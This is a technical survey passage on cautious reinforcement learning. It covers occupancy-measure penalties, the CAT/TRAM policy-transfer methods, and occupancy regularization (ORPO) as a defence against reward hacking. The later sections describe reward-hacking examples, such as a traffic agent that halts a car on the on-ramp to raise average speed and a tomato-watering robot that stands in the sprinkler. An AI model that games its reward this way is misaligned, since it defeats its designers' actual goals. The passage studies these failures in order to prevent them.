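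A barrier on total danger exposure fails because its slope is unbounded and it combines all time steps in a single logarithm. Even with a smooth penalty on the exposure at each step, the shadow reward depends on every pair in the danger set, so 1,000 such pairs make the smoothness constant in the bounds 1,000 times larger. Penalties on the occupancy of individual states fit the analysis much better, but the designer must then set a limit for each dangerous state instead of one limit for all of them.

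## Adding caution when old policies meet a new task

The methods so far train a policy for one reward and one caution function. But a warehouse may gain a new danger zone after its robots have finished training, and retraining them can take too long. Chehade, Bedi and colleagues (2024) proposed Caution-Aware Transfer (CAT), which builds a policy for a new task from old policies without further training. They released it as a preprint in August 2024, then revised and extended it under the title *TRAM*.

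### Reusing old policies

CAT extends a method that *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) presents for ordinary rewards. The method assumes that the rewards change from task to task but the transition probabilities stay the same.

The agent uses generalized policy improvement to choose among the old policies. Let $Q_j(s,a)$ be the expected return on the new task if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows old policy $j$. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value under any of the old policies.

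Suppose an agent can move from a start state to A or B. In A it can stay or move to D, and it cannot leave B or D. Policy 1 goes to A and stays there. Policy 2 goes to B and stays there, but from A it would move to D. On the new task, the agent earns 1 per step in A, 0.5 in B, 2 in D and nothing in the start state.

With $\gamma=0.9$, policy 1 has a return of 9 and policy 2 has a return of 4.5. With generalized policy improvement, the agent reaches D and gets a return of 17.1, although neither old policy reaches D from the start. At the start, going to A and then following policy 2 has a value of $0.9\times(1+0.9\times20)=17.1$, so the agent goes to A. At A, moving to D has a value of $1+0.9\times20=19$, while staying has a value of at most 18.1, so the agent moves to D.

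If the action values are exact, the combined policy does at least as well as the best old policy from any starting state. Choosing one action by the rule and then following the old policy that looks best is at least as good as following any old policy throughout. The same argument applies to every later step.

Computing $Q_j$ for a new task would normally require a new round of learning for every old policy. Successor features avoid this when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r=\phi\cdot w$. For a delivery robot, the features might be parcels delivered and minutes used. The successor features of policy $j$ are the discounted totals of these features:

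$$\psi_j(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_j\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi_t\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big],\qquad Q_j(s,a)=\psi_j(s,a)\cdot w.$$

The agent learns $\psi_j$ once. Suppose an old policy's discounted totals are 8 parcels delivered and 20 minutes spent. If each parcel adds 1 to the reward and each minute subtracts 0.1, the policy's value is 6. If a new task raises the penalty to 0.3 per minute, the value falls to 2, which the agent can compute with only one multiplication per feature.

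Successor features satisfy the same kind of recursion as ordinary values, $\psi_j(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[\phi+\gamma\,\psi_j(s',a')]$, where policy $j$ chooses $a'$, so an ordinary value-learning algorithm can learn them. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) traces the idea to Dayan in 1993 and explains that the order in which an agent visits states depends on its policy as well as the environment. Successor features therefore describe where an old policy goes, which may be far from where a good policy for the new task would go.

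If there is one feature for each state-action pair, equal to 1 when the agent uses that pair and 0 otherwise, then the successor features $\psi_j(s,a)$ are the unnormalised occupancy measure $\lambda$ of an agent that starts with action $a$ in state $s$. In the example, an agent that moves from A to D makes 1 discounted visit to A and 9 to D, so its value is again $1\times1+9\times2=19$.

### Transfer with a variance penalty

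In 2021, Gimelfarb and colleagues introduced *risk-aware successor features* to account for risk in this kind of transfer. The method approximates the entropic risk measure using the mean and variance of the return. Chehade and colleagues use it as a baseline.

The features make this approximation easy to compute for a new task. The return is the random discounted total of the features multiplied by the weights $w$. If $\Sigma_j(s,a)$ is the covariance matrix of those totals under policy $j$, the variance of the return is $w^\top\Sigma_j(s,a)\,w$. The agent therefore chooses the action and old policy with the highest value of

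$$\psi_j(s,a)\cdot w-k\,w^\top\Sigma_j(s,a)\,w.$$

With this rule, an agent can avoid an old policy whose return on the new task is unpredictable. But if the environment and the policies are deterministic, every run from a given state has the same return, so $\Sigma_j$ is zero and the penalty disappears. The agent then chooses as a risk-neutral one would. In the example with A, B and D, it moves on to D at every $k$, even if D is a pit of machinery.

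Chehade and colleagues give this as a reason to measure risk on the occupancy measure, because danger exposure and per-step variance can be positive even then.

### The rule for adding caution

CAT uses risk-neutral old policies and subtracts a caution penalty only when it chooses among them:

$$\pi(s)\in\arg\max_a\,\max_j\big\{Q_j(s,a)-c\,\rho(d_j)\big\}.$$

Here $d_j$ is the occupancy measure of old policy $j$ from the usual starting distribution. The agent computes $\rho(d_j)$ once per policy and stores it, so a decision takes little more time than in risk-neutral transfer. The designer can use Zhang and colleagues' barrier, per-step variance or KL divergence as the caution function, and can change it without retraining anything. A weight of 5 in CAT corresponds to $c=0.5$ in the first section's units when $\gamma=0.9$.

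*TRAM* adds penalties for energy use, jerky movement, and time in danger combined with time away from a target. These penalties are linear in the occupancy measure, so a designer could also build them into the reward.

#### Why the old policies ignore risk

Chehade and colleagues argue that training policies to avoid one kind of risk can remove behaviour that would be useful for avoiding another. If all the old policies learned to avoid a noisy corridor, none of them can help when that corridor is the only way around a new danger zone.

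In a motivating example on a grid, transfer from risk-aware policies had a failure rate of about 80 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent for transfer from risk-neutral policies. Training with risk in mind can evidently backfire, but we can't judge how often it does from one grid built to make the point.

An early version of *TRAM* goes further and claims that risk-neutral training preserves the widest range of behaviour, which isn't true in general. If the short, wet route earned the most reward in every old task, a delivery robot with only risk-neutral policies would always take that route. Adding a few policies trained to avoid wet floors would widen its range. The revised appendix corrects the claim by making the wider range an explicit assumption and noting that risk-neutral training doesn't guarantee it.

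#### The same penalty for every action

The penalty $c\,\rho(d_j)$ depends on the old policy but not on the action. The delivery robot shows why this matters. Suppose it has one old policy that always takes the wet route and another that always takes the dry one, and $\rho$ is the danger exposure. With $\gamma=0.9$, the scores are:

| Old policy followed afterwards | Score for the wet route now | Score for the dry route now |
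|---|---:|---:|
| Always wet | $10-c$ | $9.6-c$ |
| Always dry | 6.4 | 6.0 |

The wet route has the higher score in both rows, so the robot takes it at every $c$. When $c$ is large, the best score is 6.4, for taking the wet route once and the dry route on every later trip. But the robot repeats this calculation before each trip, so it never takes the dry route.

If the robot instead had to choose one old policy and keep to it, it would choose the dry one whenever $c$ exceeded 4. CAT's penalty can steer an agent away from an old policy that behaves dangerously, but it can't discourage a dangerous action that the agent combines with a safe old policy.

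### Tests on grids and a robot arm

The 2024 experiments used ten test grids and a barrier with a limit of 0.5. The baseline replaced the barrier with the variance of the return. CAT avoided the danger zones, unlike the baseline. Chehade and colleagues also compared the methods with and without danger on the high-reward path. CAT took the path when it was safe and became cautious when it wasn't, while the mean-variance method was cautious in both cases because of its risk-averse training. They report the grid comparisons in figures and give no failure rates in the text.

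The comparison with return variance gives CAT an advantage, because only CAT uses the map of the danger zone. A stronger baseline would subtract a penalty from the reward in the danger zone and then apply ordinary generalized policy improvement. The grid and arm experiments don't include this baseline. They also don't include an agent that optimises CVaR, so we can't tell from the results whether occupancy penalties work better than optimising CVaR.

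A limit of 0.5 is also generous, since it allows the agent to spend almost half of its discounted time in danger. The barrier penalty is only $\log 2\approx0.69$ higher at an exposure of 0.25 than at zero exposure.

The arm experiment used Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm that has to bring its tip to a goal. The agent chose from nine combinations of joint torques. Chehade and colleagues trained four risk-neutral policies on different goals, then set a new goal and added a danger region. They ran this single test task 100 times with $c=5$ and counted a failure whenever the tip entered the region.

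*TRAM* reports failure rates of 85 per cent for risk-neutral transfer and 26 per cent with the caution penalty; the 2024 version shows the outcome only as a bar chart. With 100 runs, the second rate has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference. The arm finished slightly further from the goal with the penalty, but the distance is shown only in a figure.

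This is the best evidence that the rule can work despite the problem with the delivery robot. A single torque choice moves the arm only slightly, so the outcome may depend heavily on which old policy is controlling it. But the experiment has one goal and one danger region, and a 26 per cent failure rate would be far too high for an arm working next to people.

### A harder test in Safety-Gymnasium

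Chehade and colleagues later added experiments in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for testing safe reinforcement learning. A small robot must reach a goal on a flat surface, and the researchers add a circular danger zone after training. In 1,000 runs, the robot entered the circle 50.2 per cent of the time with risk-neutral transfer and 20.9 per cent with *TRAM*. Mean-variance transfer was only slightly better than risk-neutral transfer. The researchers also measured CVaR, but only to score danger exposure in the worst runs, and no method in the comparison trained on it.

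A second set of experiments used a different goal and 39 old policies. It compared *TRAM* with constrained PPO, a policy-gradient method trained for 750,000 steps on the new task itself, with a target of entering the circle in at most 10 per cent of runs.

| Method | Reached the goal | Entered the danger circle |
|---|---:|---:|
| Constrained PPO | 99.7% | 24.0% |
| *TRAM*, $c=64{,}000$ | 63.0% | 36.0% |
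| *TRAM*, $c=128{,}000$ | 36.6% | 29.0% |
| *TRAM*, $c=1{,}000{,}000$ | 10.2% | 8.6% |

The two smaller weights gave worse results than PPO on both measures, so Chehade and colleagues' statement that neither method dominates the other is correct only for the largest weight, in the last row. At that weight the robot rarely entered the circle but also rarely reached the goal.

The useful values of $c$ are this large because the estimated action values range from about 100 to 100,000, while the penalty is a probability between 0 and 1. A weight of 5, which worked for the arm, would have almost no effect here.

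A larger weight doesn't always make the robot safer. With the largest circle, raising $c$ from 128,000 to 256,000 increased the share of runs that entered it from 45.0 to 55.3 per cent and reduced the share that reached the goal from 43.3 to 39.0 per cent. Each figure comes from 300 runs, and chance would not usually produce a difference of ten percentage points. Chehade and colleagues attribute such reversals to the limited number of runs and to switching between old policies with similar risks.

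Switching did help in another test, which used a smaller circle. When the agent chose which old policy to follow in each state, it reached the goal in 72 per cent of runs and entered the circle in 22 per cent. When it kept one old policy for a whole run, the closest result was reaching the goal in 46 per cent of runs and entering the circle in 29 per cent.

These later experiments provide less evidence about occupancy-based caution than they seem to, because the stored penalty is the probability that an old policy enters the circle at all, which isn't a function of the occupancy measure. A robot that crosses the circle in one step gets the same penalty as one that stays inside it.

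It also makes adaptation slower. When the circle moves, the designer has to run every old policy again, at about 0.94 seconds per run. With 100 runs for each of the 39 policies, this would take about an hour on one processor, or a minute and a half if all the policies ran in parallel. By comparison, PPO's training took about 40 minutes. A penalty on danger exposure wouldn't need the new runs, because the designer could add up stored occupancies over the new circle.

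Storing occupancies seems practical. For one old policy, Chehade and colleagues estimated the occupancy measure on an 80-by-80 grid of feature values. The estimate after 50 runs differed from the one after 200 runs by about 0.013 in total variation. However, the 200 runs include the first 50, so the true error of the 50-run estimate is probably larger.

Chehade and colleagues also applied the rule to two 7-billion-parameter language models. A reward model scored the responses, and the penalty was a KL divergence from a safe reference model. Transfer without the penalty got the highest reward-model score, but the GPT-4 judge rated the responses from *TRAM* better overall. The researchers describe the experiment as a test of the scoring idea, not of occupancy control.

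### Safe policies and a dangerous combination

In all these experiments, the agent assesses each old policy separately but follows a combination of them. The example with A, B and D shows how badly this can go wrong.

Suppose D is now a danger zone and the exposure limit is 0.5. Neither old policy visits D from the start, so both have an exposure of 0 and a barrier penalty of $-c\log 0.5\approx0.69c$. CAT subtracts the same amount from every score, so its choices don't change. The agent still goes to A and then to D, whatever the value of $c$.

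The combined policy spends 10 per cent of its discounted time in the start state, 9 per cent in A and 81 per cent in D. It is far over the limit, where the barrier is infinite. *TRAM* has an optional screen that removes old policies whose own risk is too high, but both policies here pass it.

This can happen even when the old policies are well trained. Policy 1 is optimal for a task where only A gives a reward. Policy 2 is optimal for a task where B gives a reward of 2 and D gives 1, since going straight to B is worth 18 and going through A to D is worth only 8.1. From A, however, D is the best state policy 2 can still reach.

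The same behaviour made generalized policy improvement attractive. The agent found a higher-reward path that neither old policy would have taken from the start, but the stored caution values cover only the paths of the old policies.

The revised appendix to *TRAM* includes a check for this problem. It measures the distance between the combined policy's occupancy measure and a mixture of the old policies' occupancy measures by summing the absolute differences. If the caution function is convex, the combined policy's caution value is at most the average of the old policies' caution values, weighted as in the mixture, plus $L$ times this distance, where $L$ limits how fast the caution function can change.

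In the example, the distance is 1.62 for any mixture that gives policy 1 a weight of at least 0.1. Since $L=0.5$ for danger exposure, the check gives a maximum exposure of $0+0.5\times1.62=0.81$, which is exactly right. But to find the distance, the designer has to know or estimate where the combined policy goes. At that point it is simpler to measure the danger exposure directly, preferably in a simulator.

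### What the performance bound guarantees

The 2024 version of CAT comes with a theorem. It compares an optimal policy for new task $i$ with the policy CAT produces, and limits the difference in their scores (return minus $c$ times caution) to

$$\frac{2\,\lVert r_i-r_j\rVert}{1-\gamma}+(4L+K)\,c.$$

The norm is the largest difference between the rewards of the new task and old task $j$, so the closest old task gives the best bound. $K$ is the largest absolute value the caution function can take. $L$ is its Lipschitz constant, so two occupancy measures whose entries differ by a total of $x$ have caution values that differ by at most $Lx$.

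The logarithmic barrier, which CAT used in the grid experiments, has neither constant because its value and slope are unbounded near the limit. The revised appendix therefore requires a safety margin. If the exposure stays at least $\epsilon$ below the limit, $L$ is at most $1/\epsilon$. The combined policy must also keep this margin, and the appendix acknowledges that safe old policies don't ensure that it will. In the example, both old policies have a margin of 0.5, but the combined policy exceeds the limit by 0.31.

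The original proof also assumes that the caution value hardly changes between successive states, which is a poor assumption near danger. For example, the expected danger exposure under policy 2 is 0 starting from the start state, 0.9 from A, and 1 from D.

Even when the constants exist, the bound is very loose. Danger exposure has $L=0.5$ and $K=1$, so the second term is $3c$. In the example, the closest old task is the one for policy 2, and its rewards differ from the new ones by at most 1.5. The first term is therefore $2\times1.5/0.1=30$, although no policy can earn more than 17.1 from the start.

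At $c=20$, staying in A scores 9, while CAT's policy scores $17.1-0.81\times20=0.9$. The difference of 8.1 is within the theorem's bound of 90, but the agent is still in the danger zone.

A better-matched old task would shrink the first term, but the second would still be too large to say anything about safety. The entries of two occupancy measures can differ by a total of at most 2, so the penalties of any two policies differ by at most $2Lc$. An agent that uses generalized policy improvement and ignores danger completely therefore satisfies the bound

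$$\frac{2\,\lVert r_i-r_j\rVert}{1-\gamma}+2Lc,$$

which is never larger than CAT's. The theorem can't be evidence that CAT makes an agent more cautious, because it gives CAT no advantage over an agent with no caution at all.

The revised appendix has a different proof that doesn't need the assumption about successive states. It shows that the combined policy's return satisfies

$$Q(s,a)\;\ge\;\max_j\big\{Q_j(s,a)-c\,[\rho(d_j)-\rho_{\min}]\big\},$$

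where $\rho_{\min}$ is the lowest caution value among the old policies. The proof follows the argument for generalized policy improvement. Delaying a penalty by one step multiplies it by $\gamma$ and can only make it smaller, so each further step of the rule preserves the inequality.

The bracket is zero for the safest old policy, so the agent's return is never lower than that policy's would be. This guarantee is useful, but it doesn't limit risk. Chehade and colleagues state that the revised bounds do not establish that the agent trades off return and risk optimally or that it complies with a risk limit.

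Errors in the estimated values weaken even the guarantee on return. If every estimate is accurate to within $\eta$, the guaranteed return falls by $2\gamma\eta/(1-\gamma)$, which is 198 times $\eta$ at $\gamma=0.99$. In *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues identify two general problems for transfer, the lack of guarantees and the risk that adding source tasks makes the result worse. They propose optimising a conservative estimate of performance on the new task.

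### Counting danger from the current state

The obvious fix is to compute each old policy's occupancy measure from the agent's current state instead of from the start. Policy 2 then has a danger exposure of 0.9 in A, so the barrier rules it out.

That alone isn't enough. Policy 1 would stay in A, so its exposure from there is still 0. But under the rule, the agent also evaluates moving to D first and then following policy 1. This is worth 19 because policy 1 can't leave D either. CAT would pair that value with the caution value for staying in A, so the agent would still enter the danger zone.

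The calculation must therefore start from the current state and the action being considered. Moving to D now has an exposure of 0.9 under either policy, which is over the limit. Staying in A and following policy 1 has an exposure of 0 and a value of 10. The agent therefore stays, and its return from the start is 9 with no time in danger. Alternatively, the designer could restrict the agent to actions that the selected old policy would take. In this example, calculating exposure from the current state alone would then be enough.

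The repair takes little extra work if the agent has a successor feature for every state-action pair, because these features already contain the occupancies needed for any danger zone the designer might mark later. With fewer features, the repair works only if some weighted sum of them equals 1 inside the danger zone and 0 elsewhere. An arm that has learned only features of its distance to four old goals probably can't represent a new danger zone this way.

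For a linear penalty on exposure, the repair is the same as subtracting $(1-\gamma)c$ from the reward in every dangerous state and using generalized policy improvement as before. At $c=20$, each step in D earns $2-0.1\times20=0$, so moving there is worth 1 and staying in A is worth 10. The usual guarantee now applies to the penalised objective, which includes both reward and danger, so the combined policy does at least as well on it as the best old policy. In the delivery robot example, taking the wet route once before returning to the dry one scores $6.4-0.1c$, and the robot chooses the dry route when $c$ exceeds 4.

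With a curved penalty, starting afresh in every state brings back the replanning problem from the previous section. Suppose D has an exit back to A, the exposure limit is 0.15, and an old policy stays in A and leaves D as soon as it can. Spending one step in D and then returning to A for good gives an exposure of 0.09, within the limit. When $c$ is small, the extra reward makes the visit worthwhile, so the agent goes to D. Once it is back in A, the earlier visit no longer counts, so it goes again. It therefore spends every second step in D, with an exposure of about 0.47 measured from its first visit to A.

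Another approach is to estimate the risk of the combination itself, as Shabadi and Alur (2026) do in *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*. Their algorithm looks for the best way to combine trained agents and approximates each combination's value at risk, the loss that the combination exceeds only with a chosen small probability. It uses dynamic programming and the fact that the chance of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the separate chances. The same calculation gives an approximate CVaR. They prove that the approximation is asymptotically near-optimal for a broad class of loss functions, and they test it on control tasks resembling video games.

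## Staying close to a trusted policy to prevent reward hacking

A barrier or a penalty on danger exposure only works if somebody has marked the dangers. If the designer overlooks a danger or cannot measure it, an agent may earn a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted shorter commutes but rewarded the agent for the average speed of all vehicles. The agent stopped a car on the on-ramp indefinitely. Highway traffic no longer had to slow down for merging cars, so the average speed rose while the drivers behind the stopped car waited forever.

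*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes preventing reward hacking by penalising the agent for moving away from a policy that already behaves acceptably. Zhang and colleagues had used a similar penalty, based on KL divergence, in their grid experiment. *Correlated Proxies* adds a guarantee about the true reward, which nobody has written down, and derives the form of the penalty from that guarantee. An earlier workshop version, *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, 2023), tested the idea on a small grid and a vehicle-control task.

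### When a written reward is a reasonable proxy

A definition of reward hacking has to exclude written rewards that never had anything to do with the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues do this by looking at how the two rewards compare under the trusted policy. Let $r$ be the written reward, $r^*$ the true reward and $\bar d$ the trusted policy's occupancy measure. Subtract from each reward its average under $\bar d$ and divide by its standard deviation there ($\sigma$ for $r$ and $\sigma^*$ for $r^*$) to get the standardised rewards $z$ and $z^*$. The written reward is a proxy with correlation $\kappa$ if

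$$\sum_{s,a}\bar d(s,a)\,z(s,a)\,z^*(s,a)=\kappa>0.$$

Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy reward earns less true reward than the trusted policy. Under this definition, a mediocre agent that still beats the trusted policy isn't hacking.

The two rewards can disagree by any amount where the trusted policy never goes. This fits the traffic example, where human drivers rarely park on an on-ramp. The definition also covers rewards learned from data. If a learned reward's mean squared error under $\bar d$ is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least $1-\epsilon$.

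The delivery robot with two routes doesn't satisfy the definition. With only two options, the rewards either rank them the same way and have correlation 1, or rank them in opposite ways and have correlation $-1$. If the wet route is worse than the dry one all things considered, the written reward isn't a proxy at all. So suppose the robot has a third route, and the staff who set the example take the wet one only 1 per cent of the time:

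| Route | Written reward | True reward | Staff's share of trips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Long, dry | 0.6 | 0.6 | 50% |
| Short, dry | 0.8 | 0.8 | 49% |
| Wet | 1 | −1 | 1% |

The correlation is now about 0.24. An agent trained only on the written reward always takes the wet route and earns a true reward of $-1$ per step, while the staff earn 0.682.

### The bound on true reward

The guarantee comes from a short calculation. Consider the difference $z-\kappa z^*$, the part of the written reward that the true reward doesn't account for. Under the trusted policy its mean is 0 and its variance is $1+\kappa^2-2\kappa^2=1-\kappa^2$. For any other policy with occupancy measure $d$, its mean is

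$$\sum_{s,a}(d-\bar d)(z-\kappa z^*)\;\le\;\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{s,a}\frac{(d-\bar d)^2}{\bar d}}.$$

This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, after dividing one factor by $\sqrt{\bar d}$ and multiplying the other by it. The sum under the last root is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between the two occupancy measures. Rearranging gives the theorem:

$$\frac{\langle d-\bar d,\,r^*\rangle}{\sigma^*}\;\ge\;\frac1\kappa\left(\frac{\langle d-\bar d,\,r\rangle}{\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2(d\,\|\,\bar d)}\right).$$

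The agent can't compute the left side, but it can maximise the right side, which is the same as solving the cautious problem with $\rho(d)=\sqrt{\chi^2(d\,\|\,\bar d)}$ and caution weight $c=\sigma\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}$. This caution function is convex because it is a weighted distance from $\bar d$. The trusted policy makes the right side zero, so an exact maximiser can't do worse than the trusted policy on the true reward.

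For the robot, $c$ is about 0.10. The best policy gives up the long route and takes the short dry one on 96 per cent of trips and the wet one on 4 per cent. Its true reward is 0.728, which is 0.046 more than the staff earn. The theorem guarantees an improvement of at least 0.024.

However, the robot takes the wet route four times as often as the staff do. The bound applies to the total true reward, so a gain on one route can offset extra danger on another. A designer who wants no more wet trips than before must limit them separately.

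The theorem also requires that the agent use only state-action pairs that the trusted policy uses, because χ², like KL, is infinite otherwise. Even then, the right side can't always be made positive. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy improves both rewards but no policy makes the right side positive. There, the designer avoids reward hacking but may gain nothing over the trusted policy. They also show that the right side is at most $(1-\sqrt{1-\kappa^2})/\kappa$ times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. That factor is 0.63 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.12 at the robot's correlation, so the theorem can't guarantee much improvement when the proxy is weak.

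#### The exact worst case

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst true reward among all those with the given correlation. Write $g=\langle d,z\rangle$ for the standardised gain in written reward. The standardised gain in true reward is then at least

$$\kappa g-\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(d\,\|\,\bar d)-g^2}.$$

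The first term is the part of the true reward that follows the written one. The second assumes that the unrelated part is as harmful as possible. For the robot's policy, the two terms together give an improvement of 0.046. The policy achieves exactly this because, with three routes, only two standardised true rewards have a correlation of 0.24 with the written one, and the true reward in our example is the worse of the two for this policy.

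### An irreversible switch

The usual penalty in language-model training compares the two policies' action probabilities in each state the agent visits, then averages over states. It is easier to compute than an occupancy penalty because it needs only the two policies. But a small change in an action probability can greatly change which states the agent visits.

Suppose a machine has a switch that nobody can turn off again. The trusted policy presses it by accident with probability 0.0001 per step, and a new policy presses it with probability 0.01. The action probabilities differ by about one percentage point. With $\gamma=0.99$, the new policy's share of discounted time before the press is

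$$(1-0.99)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}(0.99\times0.99)^t=\frac{0.01}{0.0199}\approx0.50.$$

The machine therefore spends about half of its discounted time switched on, compared with 1 per cent under the trusted policy.

The comparison case is a harmless button that has no lasting effect and is pressed with the same two probabilities. In the table, both policies are assumed to behave identically once the switch is on.

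| | Action KL | Occupancy KL | Action χ² | Occupancy χ² |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Irreversible switch | 0.018 | 1.63 | 0.49 | 24.8 |
| Harmless button | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The action penalty is twice as high for the harmless button, because the policies keep differing there, while after the switch there is nothing left to differ about. A larger weight doesn't help. Making the action KL penalty 90 times larger would raise the cost of the switch to its occupancy value, but the button would then cost twice as much as the switch. (If the trusted policy never pressed the switch at all, both kinds of penalty would be infinite and would forbid it.)

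Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For almost any penalty on action probabilities, and any correlation between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy improves the penalised objective but lowers the true reward. Their construction resembles the switch. The trusted policy leaves a good state for a bad one with probability $1-\gamma$ per step, and the hacking policy does so with twice that probability. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the difference in action probabilities vanishes, but the share of time in these two states that is spent in the good one still falls from a half under the trusted policy to about a third under the hacking policy.

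The same effect appeared in a simulator of diabetes treatment. A policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the trusted one stayed close to it in action probabilities, but the patient's typical glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

The choice of χ² over KL matters mainly in states the trusted policy rarely visits. KL depends on the logarithm of the ratio $d/\bar d$, while χ² depends on the ratio itself. An agent that spends all its time on a state-action pair with trusted occupancy 0.0001 has a KL divergence of 9.2 and a $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ of 100. If the trusted occupancy is 0.000001, KL rises only to 13.8, but $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ rises to 1,000.

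### Estimating the divergence

Both divergences need the ratio $d/\bar d$, and counting visits won't provide it when there are too many states. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a discriminator, a neural network that learns to tell which policy produced a given state-action pair. Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), repeats these steps:

1. It collects runs from the current policy and from the trusted one.
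2. It trains the discriminator's output $f(s,a)$ to minimise $\mathbb{E}_{d}[\log(1+e^{-f})]+\mathbb{E}_{\bar d}[\log(1+e^{f})]$. The minimum is at $f=\log(d/\bar d)$, so a pair that is four times as common under the current policy should get an output of $\log 4$.
3. It averages $e^{f}-1$ over the current policy's runs to estimate χ².
4. It replaces each reward with $r-c\,e^{f}/\sqrt{\chi^2}$ and updates the policy with PPO.

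The new reward in step 4 is the shadow reward for this caution function.

To keep training stable, the algorithm caps the penalty at each step and drops the most extreme 1 per cent of ratios at each end when it estimates χ². Without the cap, training crashed with numerical errors. Making the cap ten times larger or smaller changed the results little. But the theory depends on an unlimited penalty in places the trusted policy avoids. With a cap, the reward from a hack can still outweigh the penalty if it is large enough at each step.

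### Results in five simulators

Laidlaw and colleagues chose environments where optimising the written reward was known to go wrong or could easily do so. In each, they first confirmed that the written reward and the true reward were positively correlated under the trusted policy.

- In traffic control, the written reward is average speed and the true one is the negative of the average commute time. The trusted policy imitates a standard model of human driving.
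- In pandemic control, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the written reward leaves out the political cost. The trusted policy imitates a mixture of hand-written rules and strategies that governments used during COVID-19.
- In glucose control, the agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the patient's health risk, but the written one gives priority to the cost of insulin. The trusted policy imitates a conventional controller tuned by the simulator's designers.
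- In a small grid, a robot waters tomatoes, but standing in a sprinkler makes all of them look watered and earns written reward. The trusted policy learned from the true reward and then takes a random action 10 per cent of the time.
- In language-model training, a reward model with 70 million parameters supplies the written reward and a stronger one with 8 billion supplies the "true" one. The trusted policy is a model with 1.4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on example responses.

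The table gives the median and standard deviation of the true reward over five random seeds. Each penalty is a χ² penalty at its best weight, and the occupancy penalty uses state-action pairs. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Trusted policy | No penalty | Action penalty | Occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 ± 3.53 | −1.29 ± 0.10 | −1.15 ± 0.05 | −0.93 ± 0.11 |
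| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 ± 6.86 | −12.29 ± 0.05 | −11.17 ± 0.17 | −2.65 ± 0.83 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 ± 1.6 | −74.8 ± 11.8 | −47.6 ± 0.6 | −43.4 ± 0.8 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 ± 0.14 | 6.24 ± 0.09 | 9.17 ± 0.11 | 8.54 ± 0.12 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 ± 0.80 | 16.94 ± 0.07 | same penalty | not tested |

The occupancy penalty helps in the glucose and tomato environments, where its advantage is far larger than the spread over seeds. In the traffic environment, the two penalties perform similarly. In the tomato environment, the penalised agent beat the one trained on the true reward, so the latter must not have found the best policy.

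The version that compares only states was less consistent. Combined with KL, it gave the best result in the pandemic environment, −10.24 ± 0.54. In the traffic environment, the same combination had a median of −1.34 but a standard deviation of 22.6, so at least one run must have ended in severe reward hacking.

#### Choosing the weight with hindsight

"Best weight" here means the one with the highest true reward, which a real designer can't measure. Results depend heavily on the weight chosen. In traffic, halving the best weight for the occupancy penalty left the median at −1.35 but raised the standard deviation to 30.28. Halving it again lowered the median to −54.35.

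If the designer can estimate the correlation $\kappa$, the theory should give the weight as $\sigma\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}$. In the traffic, glucose and tomato environments, the best weight was $0.2\sigma$, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.98. If the real correlations were lower, that weight was too small for the guarantee to apply.

Liu and colleagues object to this use of hindsight. They train a policy for each of several assumed correlations and keep the policy with the best worst-case return, which doesn't require knowing the true reward. They selected correlations of 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic and 0.9 for glucose this way. They acknowledge that there is still no principled way to choose the correlation, and that it's unclear which worst case is meaningful when the correlation is unknown.

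In Liu and colleagues' tests, their policies had better worst-case returns than ORPO and stayed competitive on the true reward. In the traffic and pandemic tests, they also had higher average rewards and less variation over a wide range of assumed correlations. The worst-case figures leave out runs that enter places the trusted policy never visited, because the worst case there has no limit. Liu and colleagues report the time spent in those places separately.

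### When the trusted policy is a poor guide

A penalty for leaving the trusted policy also discourages better behavior that the trusted policy rarely shows. In the pandemic simulator, the occupancy penalty recovered only 11 per cent of the gap between the trusted policy and a policy trained on the true reward, compared with 86 per cent in the glucose task. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a nearly optimal trusted policy leads to a nearly optimal result when the bound isn't negative, but this guarantee is of little use to a designer who has only a poor trusted policy.

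Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested this objection on four small grids. In each grid, they compared a trusted policy, a hacking policy and the desired policy trained on the true reward, and checked whether any penalty weight would rank the desired policy first.

The weight on the divergence penalty must be small enough that the desired policy beats the trusted one, and large enough that the desired policy beats the hack. Suppose the desired policy earns 3 more written reward than the trusted policy and has a divergence of 2 from it, while the hack earns 10 more and has a divergence of 4. The weight must then be below $3/2=1.5$ and above $(10-3)/(4-2)=3.5$, so no weight satisfies both conditions.

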